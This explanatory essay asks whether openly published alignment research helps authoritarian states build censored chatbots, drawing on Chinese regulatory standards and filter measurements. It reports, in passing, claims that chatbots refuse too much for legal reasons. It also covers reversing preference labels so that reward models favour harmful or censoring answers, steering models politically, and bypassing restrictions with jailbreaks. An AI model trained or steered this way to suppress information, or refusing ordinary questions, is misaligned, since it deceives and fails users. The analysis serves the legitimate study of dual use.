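# Does publishing alignment research strengthen authoritarian censorship?

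## What is the objection, and which methods is it about?

AI alignment research looks for techniques, called alignment methods, that make AI systems behave as their developers intend, whatever those intentions are. Much of this research concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and researchers have openly released a good deal of it as papers, datasets, software and finished models.

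The objection concerns the last clause of that definition. Companies train chatbots to refuse, or openly decline, some requests, such as one for instructions to build a bomb. A government can order the same kind of training so that a chatbot refuses questions about a massacre or a banned party. Critics therefore object to open publication because censors can also use any published method for better controlling a model's answers, and some states may get obedient chatbots and propaganda models sooner, or more cheaply, than they otherwise would. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools", though they do not want alignment research to stop.

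The objection contains two claims. The first is technical, that the methods work for a censor as they work for a safety team. The second is about uplift, meaning what a state gains from a publication beyond what it would have had without it. Examining how the training works mostly settles the technical claim. It helps much less with the claim about uplift, which depends on what states already have and what they would have worked out for themselves.

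### How a language model acquires its behaviour

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues text. In an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a base model receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with a question about the capital of Germany.

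Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers, using the same next-token prediction as before. OpenAI's early recipe used about 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million. If the sample answers to political questions are polite refusals, the model learns to refuse them politely.

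In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns from these marks to give any answer a numerical score. The language model then generates answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. A preference dataset contains the comparisons, as a collection of prompts with two or more answers each, marked to show which answer is preferred.

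Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can train the language model directly on the preference dataset, raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

Other methods start from a written document. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses for its Claude models, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and developers fine-tune it on the rewrites. A model also picks the better of two answers according to a principle, which produces a preference dataset without human labellers. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason over a written policy before it answers. Ball and Hackemann regard these methods as easier to redirect than RLHF, because a developer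 can edit the document instead of gathering new comparisons. The developer must still retrain the model.

Two other controls do not change the model's parameters. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. A classifier is a separate program that labels prompts or answers as permitted or forbidden. If it also blocks the forbidden ones, it is an external filter, as is simpler software such as a keyword list.

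The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) distinguishes a model from a system, which is the model together with its interface, content filters and other tools. A downloaded model keeps any trained-in censorship, meaning political restrictions in its parameters, but not the external filters on the company's servers.

### The same formula with the labels swapped

The reward model is the easiest place to check the technical claim, because its training rests on one short formula. For each pair of answers the software computes a loss, a number that training then reduces:

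loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

The logarithm is the natural one, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model in which the chance that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between the items' scores. The loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred answer well above the other, and it grows as the preferred answer's score drops relative to the other's.

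Suppose a reward model scores two answers to the prompt "What happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989?" Answer A describes how the army killed protesters, and answer B declines to discuss the matter. The model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. A labeller who wants an informative chatbot marks A as preferred. The difference in scores is 1.0, σ(1.0) is about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31, so training will slightly widen A's lead.

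Now a labeller following a censor's instructions marks B as preferred, while the code, prompt, answers and starting scores stay the same. The difference becomes −1.0, σ(−1.0) is about 0.27, and the loss is about 1.31. To reduce the loss, training has to lower A's score relative to B's. The correction is also larger than before, because it is largest where the scores contradict the label. The slope of the loss is now about 0.73 instead of 0.27.

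DPO has the same form. In place of each score stands the quantity

β × log(probability of the answer under the model in training ÷ its probability under the starting model)

where β is a constant that governs how far the model may move. With swapped labels, the update raises the probability of the refusal relative to the account of the killings, and it does so in the chatbot itself.

Arithmetic on a single pair proves little about a whole model, but Puri and Prakash (2026) reversed labels on a larger scale in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*. They further trained two strong open reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, either medicine or finance. Each pair had one sound answer and one harmful answer, with the harmful one marked as preferred. Before this training, the model built on Meta's Llama never scored the harmful answer higher in 799 test pairs from eight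 fields. It did so in about 88 per cent of them after training on the medical pairs, and in more than 95 per cent after training on the financial ones. Its overall score on a standard test of reward models fell by only about five points, from 83.8. A control model, trained on 1,000 pairs to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, favoured harmful advice in fewer than 10 per cent of cases.

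Reversing the labels had less effect on language models than on reward models. Puri and Prakash applied DPO with the same pairs to the two language models from which the reward models were derived. The share of test pairs in which the model rated the harmful answer as more likely rose from 25 per cent to about 70 per cent for Llama, but from 22.5 to only about 30 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen. None of the 800 open-ended answers they then checked was misaligned. The comparison is rough because the measures differ between the two kinds of model, but it suggests a limit to the label-swap argument. Although the formula is symmetrical, a thousand reversed labels may not be enough to remove what a model learned in earlier training.

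A model trained on a reversed signal can still write natural prose. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a programming error that flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty that keeps the text natural. The model kept writing natural language while training pushed it towards the most negative sentiment it could produce.

Preference training also works with political labels. In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) used DPO to move two open models to the left or right, depending on the dataset. One prompt in their right-leaning dataset asks for an analysis of President Biden's policies. The preferred answer describes devastating consequences, while the rejected answer describes positive ones.

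Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026), in *Digital Pantheon*, went further and made a separate version of Google's Gemma 3 model for each of several Flemish parties to simulate coalition talks. For each party, the preferred answers came from its manifesto, and the rejected answers were either based on an opposing ideology or noncommittal. They added DPO because, they say, a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning reverts to neutral answers under hostile questioning. Neither project concerned censorship, but the procedure would probably be the same if a ministry supplied the manifesto.

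Some methods look for bad labels so they can discount them. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) report that flipped labels occur throughout human feedback, and they offer a version of DPO that models how likely each label is to be flipped. That should help against annotators' mistakes. But labels that consistently follow one political line are not mistakes in this sense, so such a method would probably learn them like any other preference.

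So the technical claim largely holds, and it implies that the data matter most. Lambert judges that the choice among DPO and its variants matters far less than the starting model and the data. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) surveys the documentation for six families of models and similarly argues that the outcome of alignment as a whole depends more on the chosen values, and the data that express them, than on the algorithm. If that is right, it matters a good deal which part of the work researchers publish.

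### Four kinds of release

A researcher can publish a method, which is a description of how to train a model, as in the paper that introduced DPO. The description has no political content. It may also save little labour once the idea is widely known. In Lambert's textbook, for example, the reward-model loss is one line of code.

A training library is published software that carries out post-training methods. *OpenRLHF* (2024), for example, is built around the sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training and reinforcement learning. Like the formula, a library can be used to train a model toward any values, but it probably saves more work, since according to Lambert most of the difficulty is in preparing the data correctly and running the training across many machines.

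A preference dataset is different because it spells out somebody's values pair by pair, which makes it less useful to a person with other values. A dataset about weapons and self-harm contains no approved answer on Tiananmen Square, so a censor who downloads it must still write the political prompts and answers or pay someone to do so. The dataset could still help make the rest of the chatbot pleasant to use. Chalkidis treats publishing such data as a separate, optional step, which a company may skip because it considers the data proprietary and a competitive advantage.

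Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download, run and train further. They contain the results of pre-training, which a newcomer would find the hardest part to reproduce, and any behaviour the developer has trained in. Chalkidis classes OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini as closed, and Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen as open-weight.

Model weights, preference data and methods can be released separately. A company can release a model's weights and keep the preference data private, and a university group can publish a method without releasing any model. Evidence that a state built its chatbot on downloaded weights therefore does not by itself show that published alignment research helped it.

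### Censorship, propaganda and the Chinese evidence

In this objection, censorship means a state keeping information or opinions from people because of their political content, either directly or by giving orders to companies. A chatbot can censor by refusing a question or by leaving the forbidden part out of its answer. Propaganda is material that a state produces or commissions to promote its own account of events, through falsehood, selective facts or one-sided argument. An answer that calls the events of June 1989 a lawful restoration of order and omits the deaths is both censorship and propaganda.

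Ball and Hackemann use the broader terms censorship and manipulation, and include companies and owners who push their own views through a chatbot. They concede that the boundary is not always clear, since societies disagree about where free speech ends and punishable hate speech begins. They argue that even under a strict definition, a restriction is misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights such as freedom of expression and access to information. By that standard, refusing to say what an army did to its own citizens is misuse, but refusing to explain bomb-making is clearly not.

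Most of the evidence comes from China, partly because evidence is easier to get there. The Chinese government has written rules that require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", so outsiders can check the chatbots' answers against them. China and the United States also have most of the companies that build leading models.

Several of those companies upload their models to Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models, where foreign researchers can question them without the Chinese service's keyword filter. In 2024, Yu compared the two versions of several models for *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, and found that some gave different answers depending on the version. Several of the existing benchmarks for censorship in language models also deal specifically with Chinese censorship.

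Ball and Hackemann cite reports of state intervention, or of attempts to build models that follow the government's line, in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran. Findings from China may not carry over to these countries. China has large laboratories and many skilled engineers, so a foreign paper may add little to what they could do unaided. A state with a small AI industry could gain more from the same paper, or it could lack the people and computers to use it.

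## How does the argument against publishing run?

The position paper *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, by Ball, an AI researcher in Munich, and Hackemann, a political scientist, states the objection most fully. It won the award for outstanding position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's leading conferences. In *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) praise its real-world evidence and its scope, which they say extends to all authorities and not just one country or company. But Ball and Hackemann mainly discuss alignment methods and say little about publishing them. Concluding that researchers should publish less requires several additional steps, which have the least support.

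### Ball and Hackemann's case

They are concerned with people who deliberately use a working method for a bad purpose, rather than with AI systems that pick up the wrong goals by accident. They count as misuse both human rights violations and alignment that serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users, who can neither see nor contest the decisions. They think two groups can do this on a large scale: states, which can order companies to comply, and the companies that train large models, which control the process directly. They mostly leave out people who fine-tune somebody else's model, because those people have fewer resources and less reach. That omission matters for the question of publication because small teams with little money probably save the most from free methods and software.

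Ball and Hackemann divide control over a chatbot into three layers. A developer can filter the pre-training text, shape the model's answers in post-training, or add controls that operate while the model runs, such as a system prompt or a classifier. Their ratings of the three are qualitative judgements, not measurements:

| | Filtering pre-training text | Post-training | Controls while the model runs |
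|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The pre-training pipeline | The model's weights | The running system |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of modification | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of the change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Filtering the pre-training text changes a model most deeply, because the model cannot describe an event missing from that text unless later training or the conversation supplies the facts. It also requires the developer to train a model from scratch. Post-training costs less, but other people can undo the changes with further training or bypass them with clever prompts. An operator can rewrite a system prompt immediately and at almost no cost, but this leaves the model's knowledge unchanged.

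If these ratings are right, the easiest controls also need the least research. A ministry can write a paragraph of instructions or a list of banned words without a paper on preference training. Published alignment methods matter mainly for post-training. They also matter to some extent for classifiers, since Ball and Hackemann point out that a more precise classifier makes censorship more effective too.

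Ball and Hackemann give examples for every layer, mostly from press reports. According to a 2024 Financial Times article, Chinese companies remove "problematic" material before training and compile keywords that violate "core socialist values". The People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" of text that party leaders consider safe for training. Ball and Hackemann also cite research in which Western models censored their answers when prompted in Simplified Chinese, because the state has already censored the text available in that script.

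The argument's evidence about post-training comes from a Wall Street Journal report on China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model's answers are safe, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In May 2024 the regulator revealed plans for a chatbot that would follow political guidelines, including the 14-point philosophy of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

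The cases of control at run time come from China and the United States. Financial Times journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because an external filter had caught it. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot, and its political tone soon shifted, apparently because of changes to the system prompt. Grok praised Hitler after one new instruction to be more "politically incorrect".

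These cases are good evidence that governments and owners try to control what chatbots say about politics, but weaker evidence about the role of alignment research. Nobody applied an alignment method to make Western models repeat the gaps in censored Chinese text. Keyword lists are an old tool of internet censorship, and Grok's operators only had to edit some instructions. The required refusals come closest to the methods that alignment researchers publish, but the regulator's demands determine their political content, and it is unclear from this case where the companies' engineers learned to train for them. Grok's praise of Hitler does suggest that better methods could help a manipulator, since a more precise method might avoid the embarrassing side effects that crude control can have.

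Ball and Hackemann think the matter is urgent because more people now get information from chatbots. They cite a six-country survey in which the share of people using generative AI weekly rose from 18 per cent in 2024 to 34 per cent in 2025. They also worry that a handful of companies dominate the market while many governments are becoming more authoritarian. A company that wants to sell in China must follow Chinese rules, and they suggest it might apply those rules to everyone to avoid paying for regional versions.

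Ball and Hackemann discuss two opposing views. The first is that alignment research should stop. A libertarian might say that adults can decide for themselves what to read, and that nobody asks Microsoft to inspect every Word document for dangerous content. Jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's restrictions, would then be a kind of "freedom insurance", like the software people use to evade national firewalls. Against this view, Ball and Hackemann cite suicides that followed conversations with chatbots, the help an unrestricted model could give criminals and terrorists, and the greater damage badly aligned systems could do as they become more autonomous.

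On the second view, the risk is exaggerated. One argument for this is that laws and courts restrain governments, at least in liberal democracies. Ball and Hackemann reply that many countries have no comparable laws, and that the US constitution might even protect a private company that manipulates its chatbot. The other argument is that governments can censor AI in other ways, such as banning foreign models, as China has done. Ball and Hackemann mention this argument but do not answer it. It is the more important one here, because a state gains less from reading about a method if it has good substitutes.

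### Earlier versions of the worry

Mona Wang, who studies online censorship, and Kerem Göksel, a language-model engineer, made a broader claim in *AI Alignment Is Censorship* during the first months of the second Trump administration. They define censorship as any intentional suppression of content from an information system by states and corporations, and conclude that all alignment is censorship. They do not think all censorship is objectionable, but they object that the word "alignment" makes the practice sound benign and draws attention away from the people who control it. They say debates about AI risk concentrate on models or users becoming too powerful and neglect companies and the states behind them.

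Some of Wang and Göksel's examples are American. In the months before the 2024 presidential election, OpenAI instructed ChatGPT, in its system prompt, to refuse general questions about voting procedures in the United States. Wang and Göksel expect language models to suppress more than social media does, partly for legal reasons. American law makes it difficult to hold a platform liable for what its users post. An AI company that claims to produce its own content may be liable for all of it, which gives the company a reason to make its models refuse too much. They also expect restrictions to persist, because developers train new models partly on text generated by older ones.

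Wang and Göksel's definition is probably too broad. Much of post-training teaches a model to answer questions at all, which they acknowledge when they say that it makes the outputs meaningful. Their definition also groups safety refusals with political ones, which Ball and Hackemann's definition of misuse keeps separate. Neither pair asks for secrecy. Wang and Göksel want developers to open up their data and alignment processes, and funders to support research on measuring and evading censorship.

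An even earlier exchange took place in 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively. A user called diodio_yang, a Chinese national who works in machine learning and is active among dissidents abroad, described a fear about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The argument started from China's Zero-COVID policy, which used an app to control where people could go. diodio_yang suspected that the policy ended mainly because it had become too expensive, and thought that the state could have afforded to continue it with the technology of 2030. diodio_yang also argued that AI tends towards monopoly, that totalitarian governments will want to use it, and that alignment research is developing the ability to give it chosen values.

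The replies were divided. One alignment researcher found the prospect very scary and judged it at least a tenth as important as the risk of AI taking over, the researcher's own field. Another person wrote that the day humanity solves alignment, the Chinese Communist Party gains unlimited intelligence and power, and added that the Party might itself invest in the problem and solve it. A sceptic thought that humanity would be lucky if AGI followed any human values, and that an AI loyal to a government would probably raise the quality of life so much that the lack of freedom would matter little. diodio_yang answered that this assumes the leaders' interests match the people's, which is a "big IF in the long run". Someone else was fairly optimistic because totalitarian governments often liberalise over decades or centuries.

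Only one reply touched on publishing, and it concerned a work of philosophy, Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which considers whether extreme risks could justify limits on freedom. The reply mentioned a complaint that publishing it was irresponsible because a bad government could cite it to justify actions it "wanted to take anyway." Though said in passing, that phrase raises the difficulty that the case against publishing alignment methods has to overcome, which is that a government that already wants to censor might do so without the research.

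Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, also write about AGI, but examine more closely how alignment could help someone misuse it. They distinguish techniques that fail to prevent misuse from techniques that facilitate it. A successful jailbreak shows only that a technique failed to prevent misuse. To show that a technique facilitates misuse, one must argue that it makes misuse more likely. They argue that an unaligned system is too unpredictable to carry out anybody's plans, whereas an aligned one follows instructions, including bad ones. They add that one could in principle align an AI with everybody whose interests count, so that nobody is excluded and harmed. In practice, its designers, or a government that coerces them, can use the same techniques to retrain it.

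### From dual use to a case against publishing

The case against publishing needs five claims to be true together. The authors above support some of them and leave others alone.

| Claim | Ball and Hackemann | Wang and Göksel | diodio_yang | Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods can serve any values | Argue for it | Argue for it | Assumes it | Argue for it |
| Authoritarian states want compliant models | Argue for it, with cases | Argue for it, and extend it to the United States | Assumes it | Consider it plausible |
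| Publication makes those models cheaper or better | Argue that better methods help censors, without isolating publication | No position | No position | Argue that techniques make harmful systems easier to train, without isolating publication |
| The state would not have got there anyway | No position | No position | No position | No position |
| The harm exceeds the benefits of openness | Reject a halt to research and ask for more disclosure | Ask for more openness | No position | Find the effect of releasing powerful weights uncertain |

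On the paper's website, Ball and Hackemann summarize their case in three claims: alignment methods have both good and bad uses, the bad uses are already happening, and the time to act is now. None of these claims is about publication. In *The other side of AI safety* (2026), a press release from Ball's university, LMU, Ball says the two hope to raise awareness of the risk. Citing them as advocates of withholding research would be wrong, particularly because they want companies to disclose their alignment policies, methods and datasets, at least to independent auditors.

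The claim that publishing alignment methods makes compliant models cheaper or better is easily confused with the claim that the methods themselves do. A company could develop an excellent alignment method, keep it secret and use it to censor its own chatbot, and Ball and Hackemann's warning would still apply. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote the developers of Constitutional AI admitting that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". The developers had no reason to exaggerate these dangers, so their admission is useful evidence about the method, but it doesn't show how much a state saved by reading the paper instead of working out something similar.

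The objection's biggest gap is that it doesn't show the state needed the published research. The forum reply about the Communist Party solving alignment itself counts against the objection on this point. *alignment to evil*, a later post on the same forum, describes another route. It says that an authoritarian ruler who understands what an organisation working on superintelligent AI could achieve will use the army and police to take control of it, and will then decide whom the AI serves. Secrecy would be a poor defence against such a ruler, who would already control the researchers.

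Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss the harms and benefits of releasing model weights openly. Releasing a powerful model gives more people the chance to misuse it, but it also helps independent safety researchers and avoids concentrating power in a few hands. They think the net effect is uncertain. A paper describing a training method releases less than a powerful model does, so both the harms and the benefits would be different.

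### What would count as uplift?

To measure uplift, one has to imagine that the publication did not appear and that everything else was the same up to that point. One also has to fix a state and a goal, such as a chatbot that declines a given list of political questions and still answers ordinary ones well. If the publication lowers the cost of reaching that goal, then

uplift = cost of the cheapest route without the publication − cost of the cheapest route with it

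One can also compare the time a state needs with and without the publication, or the quality it reaches on a fixed budget. Without the publication, the state's cheapest route may be another published method, its own research, hiring someone who knows the technique, or an external filter, as long as it achieves the same goal.

Suppose a ministry can build its chatbot for $2 million by following a published recipe (the figures here are invented). Without the recipe, it could do equally well with a filter and human reviewers for $2.5 million, or develop its own recipe for $3 million. The uplift from publication is $0.5 million, the saving over the cheapest alternative. It would be $1 million if filters did not exist.

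If four research groups have published equally good recipes, withholding any one of them changes nothing, while withholding all four costs the ministry $0.5 million. A single researcher can therefore truthfully say that one more paper makes no difference, even though publication across the field does help the ministry. The ministry's saving also does not by itself harm citizens. If the ministry would have paid the higher price anyway, it has more money left over, and the public gets the same censored answers. The harm is larger if the saving brings the chatbot forward by years, or allows a government to build one when it would otherwise have given up.

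Studies of AI and biological weapons offer a model for testing uplift. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe two studies in which some groups planned an attack using only the internet, while others also had a language model. Neither study found a significant difference in how viable the plans were, although later reports from AI companies found that newer models help. For alignment methods, one could give two teams of similar skill the same base model, budget and list of political restrictions, and let only one team use the publication. The difference in their time, spending and results would be an estimate of uplift. This would work best for a new dataset, library or unpublished method, because engineers who already know a method such as DPO could not serve as the team without it.

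For methods that have been public for years, the evidence has to be historical. If a Chinese company's technical report cites a Western paper, that would show that its engineers used the method, or at least knew of it. To show uplift, one would also need to know what alternatives they had at the time and how hard it would have been to switch. It would help to find methods that Western companies kept secret and see how long Chinese companies took to develop equivalents. If a state already had an equally good censored chatbot before a method was published, publication provided no uplift for that goal.

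None of Ball and Hackemann's cases includes a comparison of this kind. The list of prompts that Chinese models must decline could become useful evidence if someone found out how companies trained their models to pass the test and what another method would have required. Ball and Hackemann also mention that the Chinese authorities blocked Hugging Face in 2023. This counts against the idea that the state depended on open releases, but only slightly, because Chinese companies evidently still reach the site to upload their models.

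## How are Chinese chatbots censored in practice?

In China, filters outside the model do much of the visible censorship of chatbots. Regulators require these filters, and many companies had used them for years before they had chatbots. A published alignment method helps a censor little if filters can do the same job, but regulators also set requirements for the model itself that filters alone cannot meet.

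### What the state requires

China's main rules for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *Artificial Intelligence in China*. They require chatbots to uphold core socialist values and prohibit content that "subverts state authority" or threatens national security, as Yu notes. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must file it with the authorities, and the regulator can take down a service that skips this step. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The founder of the AI service Alien Chat was also prosecuted over pornographic content that the AI generated, according to Chambers'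 legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

The Interim Measures contain little technical detail. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, provided some in February 2024 in a technical document called TC260-003. A draft national standard followed in May, and the final version took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), the English translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

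Bit Wise explains in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* that the draft standard largely copied TC260-003 and was only recommended, with no legal force of its own. Companies still have a reason to follow it, because they must submit their keyword list, test questions and labelling rules when they apply for a licence. The draft dropped TC260-003's requirement that anyone building on another developer's model choose one already filed with the authorities. Some readers had taken the requirement as a ban on foreign models such as Llama, while some Chinese lawyers thought a company could still get a licence after enough fine-tuning. The final standard does not restore the requirement.

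The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, violations of core socialist values, includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity. It also includes promoting terrorism and pornography, which Western companies treat as safety issues. Chinese companies therefore use largely the same tests and tools for political censorship as for some of this safety work. The second group covers discrimination. The other three cover commercial violations, violations of individual rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

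Companies look for these risks with keyword lists, classifiers and human monitors. The classifiers must cover all 31 risks, while the keywords need to cover only the 17 in the first two groups. The monitors follow changes in national policy, collect complaints and improve the service accordingly. The standard sets no fixed number of monitors, but the number must suit the size of the service.

Companies use these tools well before the public sees a chatbot. A company may not collect training data from a source if more than 5 per cent of a sample is "illegal and unhealthy", and it must filter what it collects. People then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96 per cent must pass. Once the service is running, the company must screen what users type and suspend those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. The limit was three improper questions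 in a row or five in a day, according to a 2024 Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log.

To test a model, a company needs one bank of questions to check whether its answers are safe and another to check what it refuses. The refusal bank has one set of questions the model must refuse and another it must answer.

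| | Minimum size | What it must cover | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 keywords | The 17 political and discrimination risks | Weekly |
| Questions that test whether answers are safe | 2,000 | All 31 risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 | The 17 political and discrimination risks | Monthly |
| Questions the model must answer | 500 | Subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs | Monthly |

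In the safety test, assessors draw at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's output before any filtering, so a company cannot pass by adding a good keyword list to an unrestricted model. The standard suggests fine-tuning on safety examples, and further fine-tuning or reinforcement learning when monitoring reveals problems. These are ordinary post-training methods, which gives the objection to publication some support. But the 90 per cent threshold is not very demanding, since one answer in ten can still contain something forbidden.

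For the refusal test, assessors draw at least 300 questions from each part of the question bank. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The wording is not entirely clear on whether a filter may make some of the refusals. In the final standard, the 5 per cent limit applies only to questions the model should answer, though the Financial Times described an earlier version as applying to all questions. The limit prevents a company from passing by refusing everything about China. A chatbot therefore has to discuss the political system without saying anything forbidden, which is harder than refusing and probably requires more training.

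### From 2,000 questions to 70,000

Ball and Hackemann cite Wall Street Journal figures of 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts to decline. The lower end of each range is ten times the standard's minimum.

Both sets of figures are probably right, because the standard sets minimums and officials can ask for more. Bit Wise cites the Chinese technology company NetEase, which says provincial offices of the regulator often demand higher scores than the standard requires. NetEase recommends at least 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and a refusal rate of at least 97 per cent. It sells compliance services, so it has a reason to recommend extra work, but its advice is consistent with the Journal's report. A company may also need more questions if its service works in several languages or produces images and video, since the question banks must cover them all. By December 2025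 the Journal itself was describing a 2,000-question exam, according to Telecomlive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*. The source of the 70,000 figure is still unclear.

Companies run the standard's tests themselves, and the authorities then run their own before granting a licence. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that a special team from the regulator had come to the company's office to carry out an audit. The company failed without a clear explanation and had to ask its peers what to do. It passed on the second attempt, and the process took months. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* quotes the account at length.

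According to Telecomlive's summary of the Journal's later report, specialised agencies now help companies train their chatbots for the test. The Hangzhou company's main difficulty seems to have been finding out what the regulator wanted, and its engineers would not have learned that from a foreign paper on preference training. They could learn it from competitors, and companies can now pay consultants for it. The Hangzhou account comes from only one employee, but it suggests that much of the work of complying is finding out things that alignment researchers do not publish.

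How strictly companies follow the standard is uncertain. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the standard's more stringent measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly. Bit Wise cites an anonymous technology worker in Beijing who argues that companies can use forbidden training data and conceal it. A chatbot's answers would probably be harder to hide, because officials can test them directly. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that some officials are wary of regulating too much because they fear that China would fall behind.

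Regulators do not seem to have amended the standard or the Interim Measures in 2026, but enforcement intensified. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes this to requirements for labelling AI-generated content and to new sector-specific rules. Stanciuc reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) that ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-created chatbot characters before rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July.

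In September the regulator announced that a national campaign against AI misuse had removed more than 5.6 million pieces of content. *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, says the companies behind four of the best-known chatbots had tightened their review of training data and output. Officials in Beijing had also told platforms to get better at detecting new variants of banned material. The campaign's stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, so it is only indirect evidence of tighter political censorship.

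### Where the services block a conversation

The rules require companies to use both training and filters, but they don't show how much of the censorship each accounts for. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues examined the filters of five chatbots directly in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented at the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium.

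The researchers and three experts on Chinese information controls wrote 80 questions that seemed likely to trigger censorship. They put each question in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, for a total of 240 queries. They sent every query to each chatbot five times between 9 and 16 March 2025. A program typed the queries into each chatbot's ordinary web page, starting a new chat each time so that earlier questions could not affect the result. The chatbots could search the web before answering.

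The researchers decrypted the traffic between each company's server and their own browser and compared it with what appeared on the screen. This let them distinguish a filter from a trained refusal. A trained refusal arrives as a short but complete answer, like any other text from the model. When a filter intervenes, the traffic usually contains an error code or a warning, or the answer stops partway through.

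The table gives the number of queries that each service blocked in at least one of the five runs.

| Service (company) | English, of 80 | Simplified Chinese, of 80 | Traditional Chinese, of 80 | Total, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
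| Doubao (ByteDance) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

All five companies are subject to the same Chinese rules, yet Baidu blocked 13 times as many queries as ByteDance. The filter on ByteDance's Doubao may be looser, or its model may give acceptable answers so often that the filter has little to block. Either would produce fewer blocks, so the number of blocks is a poor measure of how censored a service is overall.

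A service can block a conversation when the question arrives, during or after the web search, or while the answer is appearing. When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question on arrival, it did so in all five runs. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both forms of Chinese, along with a question about the meaning of "May 35th", code for 4 June. Baidu blocked only one question on arrival, but stopped others during the search, before sending any results to the browser.

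These input filters seem to work largely by matching words. Ablove and colleagues found that every query blocked on arrival contained at least one term, or combination of terms, that triggered the filter on its own. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in Simplified and Traditional Chinese but a largely different set in English, which suggests separate word lists for Chinese and English. Qwen blocked two English questions about disputed territory that it usually answered in full in Chinese. Doubao's traffic also contained a risk code from 0 to 13, and every blocked conversation had one of four codes, so another program may have sorted requests by risk in addition to the word matching.

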